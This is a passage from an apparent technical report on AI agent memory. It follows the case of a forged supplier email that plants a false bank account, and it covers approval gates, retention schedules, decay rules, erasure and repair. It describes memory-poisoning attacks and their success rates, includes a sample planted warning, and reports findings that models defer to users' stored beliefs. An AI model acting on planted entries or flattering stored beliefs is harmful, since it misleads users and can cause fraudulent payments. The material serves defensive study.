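PerMIT's approvals are also much broader than TMA-NM's. Once the clerk has confirmed 4471 for payments, the assistant can use it again for any amount and purpose, with no time limit. A confirmation for a €400 deposit in March would cover a €40,000 invoice in July, even if Arden had closed the account in between. TMA-NM would require a new confirmation each time the assistant relied on the email, which is safer but more tiring for the clerk. An approval that covers one supplier up to a set amount and expires after a set period might be a sensible compromise, though PerMIT leaves time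 limits to future work.

PerMIT was tested against instructions planted in one session to take effect in a later one. No attack succeeded when a language model checked the confirmations. At most 10% succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so much of the protection seems to come from keeping the text hidden. With ordinary memory search and no defence, up to 80% succeeded, although that setup also used a different search method. On four models, the checking models wrongly rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests. They also had to make roughly one decision per task, which would be a heavy load for a person.

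PerMIT can share confirmations, so that later users skip the screen once enough others have accepted an item. In a test that required ten acceptances, none of 12 planted items reached that threshold. But in the researchers' simulations, the risk of a planted item reaching it rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as ten employees might if they had all received the same convincing letter.

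### What stays unprotected

These gates only restrict the assistant's actions, so a wrong answer can still do damage. If a colleague asks the assistant which account Arden uses, TMA-NM lets it answer 4471 with a note of the source. The colleague may then make the payment on the bank's website, where no gate applies. Louck reports that planted entries continued to bias answers under every defence, including TMA-NM. PerMIT reduces this risk by hiding unconfirmed text from the model, but text that a user has confirmed for reading can still mislead it.

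A compromised trusted tool is harder to deal with. If an outsider changes the supplier register itself, the false number is labelled as trusted, and TMA-NM allows the payment unless an untrusted entry also supports that number. The two-source requirement helps only if the sources are independent. In Louck's simulations, two compromised sources with the same owner defeated a simple count of sources in 67% of attacks, while TMA-NM treated them as one source and blocked every attack. When the two compromised sources had separate owners, 67% of attacks still succeeded. Requiring three sources reduced that to zero, though few firms are likely to have three independent records of a supplier's bank account.

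## Setting how long each kind of entry is kept

A gate can stop the assistant from paying into account 4471, but the entry stays in memory and can still mislead a colleague who asks which account Arden uses. At some point the entry should stop influencing the assistant, and later the firm will probably want to delete it. Records managers use a retention schedule to set such dates in advance for whole classes of records. Most agent memories instead set them with a formula based on each entry's age or use.

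### How records managers make a schedule

US federal agencies may not destroy any record without a schedule approved by the National Archives. According to the National Archives' *Scheduling Records*, staff first work out what the agency does and which records each activity produces, then group the records into series. Purchase orders and invoices might form one series because they document the same kind of transaction, even if some are on paper and others are emails.

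The next step is appraisal, or judging what the records are worth and for how long. Guidance from the National Archives distinguishes administrative value (usefulness in daily business), fiscal value (documenting money) and legal value (protecting someone's rights). These values can run out at different times. Arden's contract might stop guiding the firm's purchases when it ends, but auditors could need it for a few more years and a court for longer still. A few federal records also have lasting historical value, and the National Archives keeps those permanently.

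Each line of the finished schedule has a trigger that starts the retention period, the length of that period, and a disposition, which is what happens when the period ends. The table shows items from the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 1.1* (2014), which covers financial records across the government, and *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which covers short-lived records. The disposition is always destruction, though several items let an agency keep records longer if it needs them.

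| Records | Trigger | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Routine correspondence about financial management | Creation or receipt | 3 years |
| Contracts, purchase orders and invoices (official copy) | Final payment or cancellation | 6 years |
| Other copies of the same documents | End of business use | None |
| Information on approved vendors | Vendor's removal from the approved list | 3 years |
| Applications for government purchase cards | Cardholder leaves or returns the card | None |
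| Records made only to produce a later record | Completion of the later record, or end of business use if that comes later | None |

The schedule bases the six years for contracts and invoices on the statute that gives people six years to bring most civil claims against the US government.

The separate line for other copies is useful for agents because an agent's entry often copies a fact that another system officially holds. If the supplier register keeps Arden's account for six years, the assistant can drop its own copy much sooner. But if the assistant made a payment based on its copy, the firm may need that copy to explain the payment. A 2026 National Archives memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, makes a similar distinction. AI output that nobody acts on is probably not a federal record, but output that an agency relies on in a decision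 may be. Output that becomes a record follows the schedule for that type of record, so an email drafted by AI is kept as long as any other email. The memo binds only federal agencies and mostly concerns chat platforms, but its test also works well for memory entries.

The last line of the table does not always let the firm delete Arden's email after extracting the account number. An agency can delete the recording of a meeting that it has fully transcribed, but the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) excludes early versions whose comments show how someone reached a decision, if the final record omits those comments. If the email said "check with accounts" and the entry did not, the firm should keep the email.

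The National Archives also tells agencies not to let individual staff set the periods for their own records. It discourages the instruction "destroy when no longer needed" because users then keep some records too long and destroy others too early, and because software can't easily carry it out. Where the general schedule uses that instruction for short-lived records, the Department of Energy (2026) adds a limit of 180 days. An agent that decides how long to keep each note has the same weakness as staff who decide record by record.

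### Counting from creation or from an event

A retention period that starts when a record is created is the easiest to automate, since the system already has the date. But if the firm signed a ten-year contract with Arden and kept it for six years from signature, it would destroy the record four years before the contract ended. Counting the six years from the final payment avoids this.

The event that starts a retention period has to be specific enough for software to recognise. The Department of Energy's *DOE 1.1 Records Disposition Schedule* (2026) sets a retention period of 20 years after final payment for the records of certain research agreements, and defines final payment as the payment together with the paperwork that closes the contract. Without that definition, one office could count the 20 years from the date of payment and another from the date the file closed.

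Some events also take a very long time to happen. The National Archives advises against using the end of an office or programme as the trigger for destroying records, since this often means keeping them much longer than necessary. An agent's memory has a further problem, because the event usually happens in another system. If the finance department closes Arden's contract in its own software and nothing notifies the memory system, the retention period never starts. Each entry with an event trigger therefore needs a fallback date on which someone checks whether the event has happened.

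### Suspending deletion for a lawsuit

A retention period can be a maximum as well as a minimum. The federal regulation *How do agencies schedule temporary records?* (eCFR) requires agencies to dispose of records when the approved period ends, apart from listed exceptions. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve material that may be evidence, overrides such a rule and suspends deletion while it lasts.

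OpenAI came under an unusually broad legal hold in 2025. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement, and on 13 May a judge ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even temporary chats and the outputs of paying developers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions or to developers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI stored the material separately, limited access to a small legal and security team, and barred any use beyond its legal obligations.

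MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the order ended by agreement between OpenAI and the news organisations. Judge Ona T. Wang's order of 9 October released OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September onwards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI kept the logs from April to September 2025, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts.

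A firm could face the same duty over an agent's memory. If it sued over the forged Arden email, it would have to preserve the 4471 entry as evidence while making sure that the assistant never paid into that account again. The firm would therefore need a way to stop the assistant from using an entry without deleting it. The National Law Review warns that some AI tools overwrite data as people work with them, so the nightly clean-up would also have to leave the original entry unchanged and put any changes in a new one.

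### How agents usually forget

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts forgetting rules into those based on an entry's age, how often the agent retrieves it, and how important it seems. The simplest rule is a fixed lifetime, such as the 28 days that GitHub first gave Copilot's memories. Other systems wait until the store is full and then delete the oldest or least used entry. Computer caches work this way too, but they hold copies of data stored elsewhere, whereas an agent's entry may be the only copy.

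Decay rules lower an entry's score gradually. An early and influential one appeared in Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of 25 characters living in a small virtual town. Each character ranked its memories by this sum, with every term scaled to between 0 and 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A language model rated the importance of each memory, and relevance was the memory's similarity to the current situation. Recency was 0.995ʰ, where h was the number of simulated hours since the character last retrieved the memory, so recency halved in a little under six simulated days. This decay affected which memories a character recalled, but it did not delete any.

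MemoryBank, also from 2023, based its rule on the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's curve of human forgetting. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same formula:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how well the system retains the memory, t is the time since its last use, and S is its strength. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use, which also resets t to zero. The companion system drops a memory when R falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.05 and t were in days, an unused memory would disappear after three days, and one used nine times would last 30 days after its last use. An account number that the assistant needs once a month would disappear long before the assistant needed it again.

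Later designs use more flexible curves. Lam and colleagues describe one based on the Weibull distribution, whose second parameter can make forgetting faster early on or delay it. It still measures time from the last successful retrieval. *Springdrift* (2026) halves an entry's confidence every 30 days but calculates the reduced value only when the agent reads the entry. The stored value never changes, so a designer who later finds 30 days too short can change the rate and apply it to the original values.

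*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) found that a half-life of about 29 days worked best for a memory tested on the issue tracker of the code editor VS Code. The memory's combination of merging and forgetting scored 97.2% for keeping the events that later activity would refer to, compared with 75.4% for keeping everything. This measures whether old material was useful, not whether it was still true. The paper suggests that the right half-life depends on the rhythm of activity in the domain, so the figure may not suit a purchasing department.

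Using one rate for every kind of fact can rank outdated facts above ones that still hold. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a cancer patient's records. When every fact has the same 90-day time scale, a genetic mutation found 160 days earlier scores 0.084, while outdated blood pressure readings score 0.218. When each type of fact has its own shelf life, the mutation scores 0.477 and the readings score zero. The system learns these shelf lives from how each type of fact has changed in the past, whereas people set them in a retention schedule.

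The choice of rule matters less when the world doesn't change. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ran an agent on simulated household tasks. It completed an average of 86 tasks in 100 without memory, 97.5 with unlimited memory, and 96 with a memory that held 50 entries and deleted the oldest first. The last two figures are too close to separate. Reddy then added three failed attempts to the store after every genuine entry. The share of relevant, successful examples among the search results fell from 15.8% to 3.8% under the oldest-first rule, but stayed near 17% under a rule that also considered success and redundancy. The agent still completed 94 tasks in 100 under the first rule and 97 under the second, a difference that could be chance. A simple rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for an agent that repeats similar tasks. The experiment had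 no facts that went out of date, so it offers little guidance on facts that can, such as bank account details.

### Relevance, truth and permission to keep

Whether an entry is relevant, whether it is true and whether the firm may keep it are separate questions. The entry on Arden's closed account is no longer true, but an auditor may need it and the firm may have a duty to keep it. A note about a colleague's illness could be true and relevant to planning a meeting, yet the firm might have no lawful reason to hold it. The address of a supplier that delivers once a year is true and lawful to keep, but irrelevant for most of the year. The decay scores of all three entries fall while they go unused, so a low score could mean that an entry is false, that it is unlawful to keep, or only that nobody has needed it lately.

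The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows why permission to keep an entry needs its own rule. Under its principle of storage limitation, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require, with exceptions such as archiving in the public interest. Under the regulation's preamble, organisations should set time limits for erasure or periodic review. A decay formula has no term for the purpose of keeping an entry. If the assistant consulted the note about the colleague's illness every day, its score would stay high, but the firm would have no more right to keep it. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data before the retention period ends.

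How much an entry is used is also a poor guide to whether it is true. Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on how often or how recently an agent used an entry can retain planted entries while discarding legitimate ones. Under MemoryBank's rule, each Arden invoice would reset the time since the 4471 entry was last used and raise the entry's strength. After a year of weekly payments to the outsider, the entry would have a strength of about 53, so R would still be 0.88 after a week without use. The outsider could raise the strength faster by sending messages that led the assistant to look up Arden's account.

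Only a new check against an independent source should restart an entry's retention period. *Zengram-Lite* (2026) partly does this by tracking confidence separately from importance. Confidence rises when something confirms a fact and falls when something contradicts it, while importance decays with time. But its confirm operation also applies when the agent merely sees a fact again, so three copies of the same forged email could raise the agent's confidence in 4471.

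Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, separate storage from use. Their system, RD-Forget, keeps every original observation in an archive. For each question, a language model selects the relevant facts and sets aside those that newer ones have replaced. It can still select the old facts when a question is about the past. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the system answered 93.6% of 78 questions about updated facts correctly, but only 60.3% when it left the replaced facts active. Models from the same family selected the facts, wrote the answers and graded them, so the scores may be too high, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points. The main drawback is that the system has to go back through the stored history for each question.

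### When a memory should stay out of an answer

Even a true entry that the firm is allowed to keep can do harm in the wrong conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 sets of memories, each paired with a question. In 200 cases, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. In another 200, the memories recorded one of the user's beliefs or traits, and the question called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 questions needed the memories.

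Unrelated memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases, and it deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 97.8%. It failed to make full use of helpful memories in 16.5%. GPT-5.2 did best on the first two measures, at 4% and 59%, but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had only a 2% failure rate on that third measure but deferred to stored beliefs in 87.5% of cases.

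The researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad, so the failure rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Newer models may also do better. But the memories clearly contributed to the failures. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, the failure rate for unrelated memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former level.

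Pulipaka and colleagues then kept only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold, which they raised from zero to 60%. Distortion by unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero and deference from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Using a language model as the filter cut distortion from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%, but hardly changed deference. This makes sense, because a user's mistaken belief about investing is relevant to a question about investing, so a relevance filter will let it through and only a check on whether it is true could stop it.

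PersistBench is about when to forget, but it doesn't test retention periods, and its memories have no ages. It also leaves out agents that use tools. Its results suggest that much of what people call forgetting should happen when a question arrives, because an expiry date would remove a memory from every conversation, including those where it's needed.

### When a check pays for itself

Expiry can also mean that the agent must check an entry before using it again. How soon an entry needs this check depends on how quickly facts of that kind change and how serious a mistake would be.

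The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that half of a class of facts change within 180 days, and that they change at a constant rate. The chance that a fact has changed t days after the last check is:

p(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/180)

If a check costs c and acting on a stale fact costs L, checking pays once p(t) × L is greater than c. Solving for t gives:

t > −180 × log₂(1 − c/L)

With a check that costs 10, the results are:

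| Cost of acting on a stale fact | Chance of change at which checking pays | Time since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | About 27 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 2.6 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | About 6 hours |

Few suppliers send invoices as often as every six hours, so in the row with the largest loss, the assistant should check the entry at every use. The same entry can belong in different rows, depending on what the assistant is about to do with it.

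The calculation assumes that the fact was correct at the last check, that a check always reveals the truth and prevents the whole loss, and that using a stale fact always causes that loss. The first assumption matters most. If there were a 1% chance that the entry had been wrong from the start, and the loss were 10,000, an immediate check would be worthwhile however new the entry was. The assistant can therefore infer very little about a planted entry from its age.

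The constant rate is also a simplification, because many facts change at predictable moments, such as when a contract is renewed. An event trigger suits those facts better than a fixed number of days. An error in the 180-day figure matters less, because the result changes in proportion to it. If half the facts took 360 days to change instead, the result would rise from 27 days to 55. A firm could estimate its own figure by counting how many accounts in its supplier register changed over the past few years.

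A decay score can be much lower than the chance that an entry is still true. With the 30-day half-life in *Springdrift*, an entry retains a sixteenth of its confidence after 120 days. But if half of such facts change within 180 days, the entry still has a 63% chance of being true. An agent should therefore keep the entry but check it before using it to pay an invoice.

### What web certificates show about expiry

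A website's certificate is a signed statement that links its domain name to a cryptographic key, and browsers use it to tell a genuine site from an impostor. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. But revocation works only if the browser gets the update, by downloading a list of revoked certificates or querying the issuer's server. The lists can be large, and queries slow page loading and show the issuer which sites a person visits. When the server does not answer, browsers have usually accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing it would block working sites whenever the server failed. An attacker who can impersonate a site can often block the query too.

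Expiry needs no message, because the certificate contains its own end date. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Two of the reasons for the change were that revocation is unreliable and that the information an issuer has checked becomes less trustworthy with age.

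A notice that Arden has changed banks resembles a certificate revocation, since the assistant will keep using the old entry if the notice never arrives. An end date on the entry would take effect even without the notice. Renewing a certificate also requires evidence that the applicant still controls the domain, and the same vote set a limit, 10 days by 2029, on how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check. Many memory designs would keep an entry indefinitely if it were retrieved often enough, whereas a certificate expires on schedule however many people visit the website.

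Short lifetimes are practical for web certificates because software renews them automatically. An assistant could recheck supplier accounts against the register just as easily, but users would soon tire of confirming every preference each month. Expiry alone would also let a thief use a stolen key for up to 47 days, so issuers still revoke certificates. For the same reason, an assistant should act on a change notice immediately, even if the entry has an end date.

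### A sample schedule for the purchasing assistant

This invented schedule sorts the assistant's entries into six classes. A real firm would have to adjust the retention periods to comply with local law.

| Class of entry | Trigger | Period | Disposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier bank accounts | Last payment into the account | 6 years | Delete; until then, check the supplier register before each payment | A mistake can cost a whole invoice, and auditors may ask which account was on file |
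| Terms from signed contracts | End of the contract | 6 years | Stop using for new decisions when the contract ends; delete after the period | The contract has its own end date, but claims may follow |
| Procedures that worked before | Change in the software or policy they rely on | None | Suspend until a person or a test confirms them | They fail when circumstances change, whatever their age |
| User preferences | User's last confirmation | 1 year | Ask the user; delete if there is no reply | Only the user knows, and the entry is personal data |
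| Unconfirmed claims from outsiders | Receipt | 30 days | Send important ones to a person; delete the rest | A planted entry has less time to take effect |
| Warnings from identified staff | Last review | 1 year | A person reviews them; no automatic deletion | The assistant seldom needs them, but losing one can be costly |

Retrieving an entry never restarts its retention period. A payment does restart the six-year period for a bank account, but that period only determines when the firm deletes the entry. The assistant still has to check the register before each payment. A legal hold suspends deletion in every class, and an entry that the assistant has acted on stays with the records of that action. Some entries will not fit any class. The National Archives treats unscheduled records as permanent until someone schedules them. The firm could similarly keep unclassified entries for a while,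 but bar the assistant from using them to justify any action. It could not keep personal data this way indefinitely.

Under this schedule, the claim in the March email would have expired on 11 April, so the assistant would have had to ask for Arden's account in July. Expiry would not have helped with an invoice due on 20 March, when only checking the claim could have revealed the fraud.

The main objection to expiry is that it discards rarely needed but vital warnings. Suppose an engineer once noted that a solvent reacts dangerously with a coating the firm orders every two years. Nobody would retrieve the note between orders, so a rule that deletes the least used entries, a decay rule or a one-year lifetime would each remove it. The firm would discover the loss only after someone had ordered the solvent again.

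*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) provides some evidence that wrong deletions are especially harmful. The study labelled memories as current or outdated and compared dropping the outdated ones with showing a model every memory unlabelled. Dropping them raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points on three models when the labels were correct, but lowered it by about 18 points with the least reliable labels. Vinayaka also tested the two kinds of labelling error separately on Claude Haiku 4.5. With 20% of the relevant labels wrong, dropping memories labelled outdated still raised accuracy by 18 points if the errors kept outdated facts, but by only about 5 if they removed current ones. However, the test counts every wrong answer equally, whereas in practice some do more harm than others. When an agent makes a payment, for example, using a closed account can do much more harm than finding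 no account and having to ask.

If every warning is kept forever, agents may go on following outdated ones, as they mostly did in Nakayashiki's experiments, so the schedule includes a yearly review. A person can confirm the solvent note in a minute, or remove it if the firm has changed the coating. The reviews become a burden only if the assistant files too many notes as warnings.

An outsider could also exploit the exemption from automatic deletion by wording a planted entry as a warning, such as "Never phone Arden to confirm payments, because the line is compromised". The last class therefore accepts warnings only from staff the system can identify. A genuine safety notice emailed by a supplier would go into the class for outsiders' claims and expire after 30 days unless an employee confirmed it, so the assistant has to send such notices to an employee well before then.

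## Deleting an entry and everything derived from it

Under the sample schedule, the assistant would delete the unconfirmed 4471 entry on 11 April. But the clean-up on 2 April has already copied the number into the supplier profile, so the assistant could find it there in July and still pay the outsider.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Suppose the entry had no expiry date, the assistant paid the outsider on 10 July, and the firm discovered the forgery four days later. If an employee then deleted the account entry, the following would remain:

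| What remains | Why |
|---|---|
| The March email and the log of the assistant's work | The firm stores them separately from the entry |
| The supplier profile | The clean-up copied the number into it |
| The entry's vector in the search index | Some indexes only mark a deleted vector as hidden |
| A saved procedure, "pay Arden from the profile" | The assistant wrote it after the July payment went through |
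| A copy in the budgeting assistant's memory | The two assistants share supplier details but not deletions |
| Last night's backup | It holds the whole store as it was before the deletion |
| The July payment | The money has left the firm |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found such leftovers in Mem0. They gave it six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, such as a door code, then searched for each secret's topic and deleted every match. No active memory still mentioned a secret, but all three secrets remained in Mem0's files. Its history table saves the text of a memory when it is deleted. Hidden vectors are also a risk, because an attacker can recover much of a text from its vector.

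Learned procedures are easy to overlook because they may not mention the deleted fact. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) lists them, along with summaries and cached outputs, as things that can stay in use after their source is gone. *OBLIVION* (2026) examines whether an agent can rebuild a withdrawn skill from remnants such as helper scripts and records of old tasks.

How the firm should handle the leftovers depends on why it is deleting the entry. It needs the forged email and the 4471 entry as evidence, so it should keep them but hide them from the assistant's search. If it has no right to hold a note about a colleague's illness, it has to erase the note and every copy, so that nobody can read it again. Repair means correcting whatever the assistant built on a bad entry, such as the supplier profile. Restoring means returning the whole memory to an earlier state, for instance after a faulty clean-up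 garbles hundreds of entries. A delete button may only hide an entry, though the person pressing it probably expects erasure.

### Destroying the keys

Ameur and colleagues built a system called LinEra that erases text by destroying the keys needed to read it. LinEra encrypts each entry under its own key and calculates a derived entry's key from the keys of its parents, the items it was made from:

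key(o) = HKDF(key(p₁) ‖ … ‖ key(pₘ) ‖ F(S, o))

Here o is the derived entry and p₁ to pₘ are its parents. S is a small secret state, F(S, o) is a value that only someone with S can calculate, and HKDF is a standard function that turns several secrets into one key. An original message has no parents, so its key is F(S, o).

To forget the March email, LinEra changes S so that it can still produce every value except the email's. S works like a tree of secret numbers, in which each number generates the two below it and the bottom row holds the values for individual items. LinEra discards every number on the path down to the email's value and keeps the numbers beside that path, which still generate the rest of the bottom row.

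Without the email's key, LinEra cannot calculate the key to the account entry, and without the account entry's key it cannot calculate the key to the supplier profile. All three become unreadable, including their encrypted copies in old backups, and the software does not have to find them. The contract entry stays readable, so the assistant can write a new profile from it.

The method depends on recording the right parents. LinEra's strict rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote an entry as a parent, much like the crudest setting of MemLineage. A looser rule counts only the three items most similar to the new entry.

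To test the system, the researchers planted 71 secrets in the ten LoCoMo conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the memories. These repeated 60 of the secrets exactly. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the secrets, or at least their subject. When each item was encrypted under an unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the summaries kept their own keys. Under LinEra's looser rule, the attacker learned the subject of 13 secrets, and under the strict rule it learned nothing.

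The guarantee does not hold if the firm kept an old copy of S in a backup, because a thief could use that copy to read everything again. LinEra also cannot erase text that another agent copied in readable form before the deletion, or a second message that repeats the same fact.

### Writing summaries that are cheap to erase

The strict rule can erase a great deal of harmless memory. If a model writes a summary after seeing 180 messages, a request to forget any one of them makes the whole summary unreadable. When a random share p of the messages is forgotten, an entry with f original messages behind it survives with a probability of roughly:

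(1 − p)ᶠ

If p is 1%, an entry derived from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one derived from 180 has a 16% chance.

Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of writing memories. In one, the model summarised a whole session and was given earlier summaries. In the other, it extracted facts from four conversation turns at a time and was given no earlier memories. They used only questions whose evidence had survived, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer.

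| Measure | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of original turns behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories erased after forgetting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
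| Answer score after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| The same, after rewriting the lost memories | 27.3 | 31.9 |

An agent that may have to erase things should therefore write its memories from small batches of messages and keep the original messages, since it needs them to rewrite the memories it loses. When memories were written from whole sessions, rewriting them after forgetting 1% of the turns took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. A stronger model might lose less detail when summarising a whole session, which could narrow the gap in answer quality. The gap in erasure should remain, because it depends on how many messages the model is given.

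Small batches have two drawbacks. The model exactly copied 68 of the 71 secrets from four-turn windows, compared with 60 from whole sessions, so small batches are slightly worse for a system that does not track lineage. A model that never sees earlier entries also can't detect that account 8820 replaces 4471, so ordinary code would have to match the entries by supplier number and field.

After a year of nightly rewrites, almost any erasure request would destroy the supplier profile. If the assistant instead assembled the profile from separate entries whenever someone asked for it, deleting one email would remove only one line.

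### Removing a harmful procedure

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that turns its own experience into written skills. After each round of 50 computer tasks, the agent wrote new skills while able to see all its existing ones. Its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62.3% in the third, then fell to 50.0% in the fifth, by which time it had 179 skills.

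Removing eight harmful skills from the final collection recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Removing those eight and every skill descended from them recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file had led to two more skills, for merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the original was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

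The margins of error in this experiment span about 30 points, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The example is better evidence than the averages that a bad procedure can persist in the skills derived from it. Calling the remaining loss of 5.6 points irrecoverable, as Shang and colleagues do, seems too strong. The model never changed, so the loss must have come from the skills still in the collection or from chance. Going back to a saved copy of the third-round collection would have restored the earlier performance but removed the 74 skills added since.

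### Returning to an earlier version

ChronoMem (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it, along with a short description of the change. It also records each write in an append-only log. A user can ask in ordinary words to return the memory to its state before the Arden email. ChronoMem then searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, combines the two rankings, and uses another model to choose among the best matches.

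Restoring a snapshot works much better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers about the earlier state of LoCoMo conversations scored 36.1 with a restored snapshot, 28.9 with ordinary memory search, and 2.3 when the researchers only told the model to ignore later information.

Choosing the right snapshot is much harder. ChronoMem picked the correct one for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo, and the correct one was among its top five for 38.9%. ChronoMem also removes the later versions after a rollback, so if it chose wrongly, someone would have to rebuild the lost entries from the log. It would be safer to show the user several dated versions and ask which to restore.

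Restoring a complete snapshot can also bring back information that the firm has erased. Suppose the assistant stores the note about the colleague's illness in April and the firm erases it in May at the colleague's request. In July, the firm restores the version of 30 April to undo a faulty clean-up. The note returns, and so does every entry that the assistant has since retired as out of date. The firm could prevent the note from returning by erasing it from every snapshot, or by keeping a list of erasures and repeating them after each restoration. Encryption with LinEra's keys would also work, provided the snapshots did not include S.

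### Repairing what the entry affected

Going back to 11 March would remove the forged account number, but it would also discard four months of genuine memories. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective repair, which needs a record of which memories the agent used for each conclusion, plan, tool call and new memory. When someone identifies a faulty entry, the system deletes it and finds everything that depended on it. It keeps whatever has independent support and redoes only the affected steps needed for a correct answer.

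In 150 test cases with GPT-4o, the selective repair corrected the answer in 85.3%. Deleting all the memories the agent had retrieved corrected only 34.0%, and having a language model decide what to repair corrected 77.3%. The selective repair also kept every good memory.

However, 26.6% of the corrected answers went wrong again when the researchers repeated the last request in a new session with the repaired memory. The rate was 78.1% for stale entries. Redoing nearly every step reduced the overall rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

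The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived entries, because the system judged that 141 of 143 candidates had independent support. It counts an entry as supported if one unaffected source backs any part of it. It would therefore keep the supplier profile, including the forged account number, because the payment terms on the same line came from the contract. Checking each field separately would avoid this.

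None of these methods can recover the July payment. Wang and colleagues note that their repair cannot undo an irreversible effect outside the agent, so the firm would have to ask its bank to recall the money. The firm also needs to know which other payments relied on the entry, so it should trace the consequences before it erases anything. Erasing the lineage first could destroy the list of payments to check.

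### Testing whether a deletion worked

A wrong answer or no answer to a question about a deleted fact is little evidence that the assistant has forgotten it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in conversations lasting one to three months. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company has hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. No other message says so directly, but a contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, and other messages give her husband's name and job.

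The researchers tested each deletion by asking about the secret through the memory's own search, then giving the same model all the surviving related records directly. The table shows the share of secrets that four models identified in a memory that stores each message separately.

| What the researchers deleted | Through the memory's own search | With the surviving records supplied |
|---|---|---|
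| The message stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| That message and ten others chosen by a language model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

Across all five memory designs, the model could still work out 39–76% of the secrets after the larger deletion. On average, deleting the right three messages would have been enough to prevent this. The language model had to choose what to delete from 20 candidates returned by the memory's search, and many of the revealing messages were not among them. Messages that are hard to find can therefore survive the deletion and be missed when someone tests it, but a different question or a better search could still retrieve them.

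LinEra would not solve this problem, because the contract and the filing do not derive from the message that stated the secret. A firm that erased the note about the colleague's illness might still hold a calendar entry for a hospital visit and an order for flowers. Deleting more records would protect the colleague better, but would also remove more of those the firm has good reasons to keep.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then deleted its source with matched agents that had never seen it. This comparison shows whether a correct answer comes from memory or from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B gave the deleted secret in 64–68% of cases, while the agents that had never seen it never did.

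The researchers deliberately left a summary containing the secret, so these figures do not show how often real systems leave one behind. In a second test, they left only the separate parts of a code and the rule for joining them, and three models reconstructed the full code in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers used complete lineage records to remove or rebuild every affected summary, the models recovered nothing.

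Saleh and colleagues also found that a test can miss a disclosure because of the answer's format. In one set of tests, Mistral's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases, but the scoring program counted none of them because the secret was in the wrong field. Testers should therefore search the full replies as well as check the scores.

A deletion test also has to check whether the agent kept what it should have. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted bad content in agents' memories, then asked the agents to clean up without telling them which entry was bad. In one example, an agent saves a payment instruction without noting that it expires on 30 June, and follows it in July. The researchers judged the cleanup by comparing the stored memories before and after, and ignored what the agents claimed to have done.

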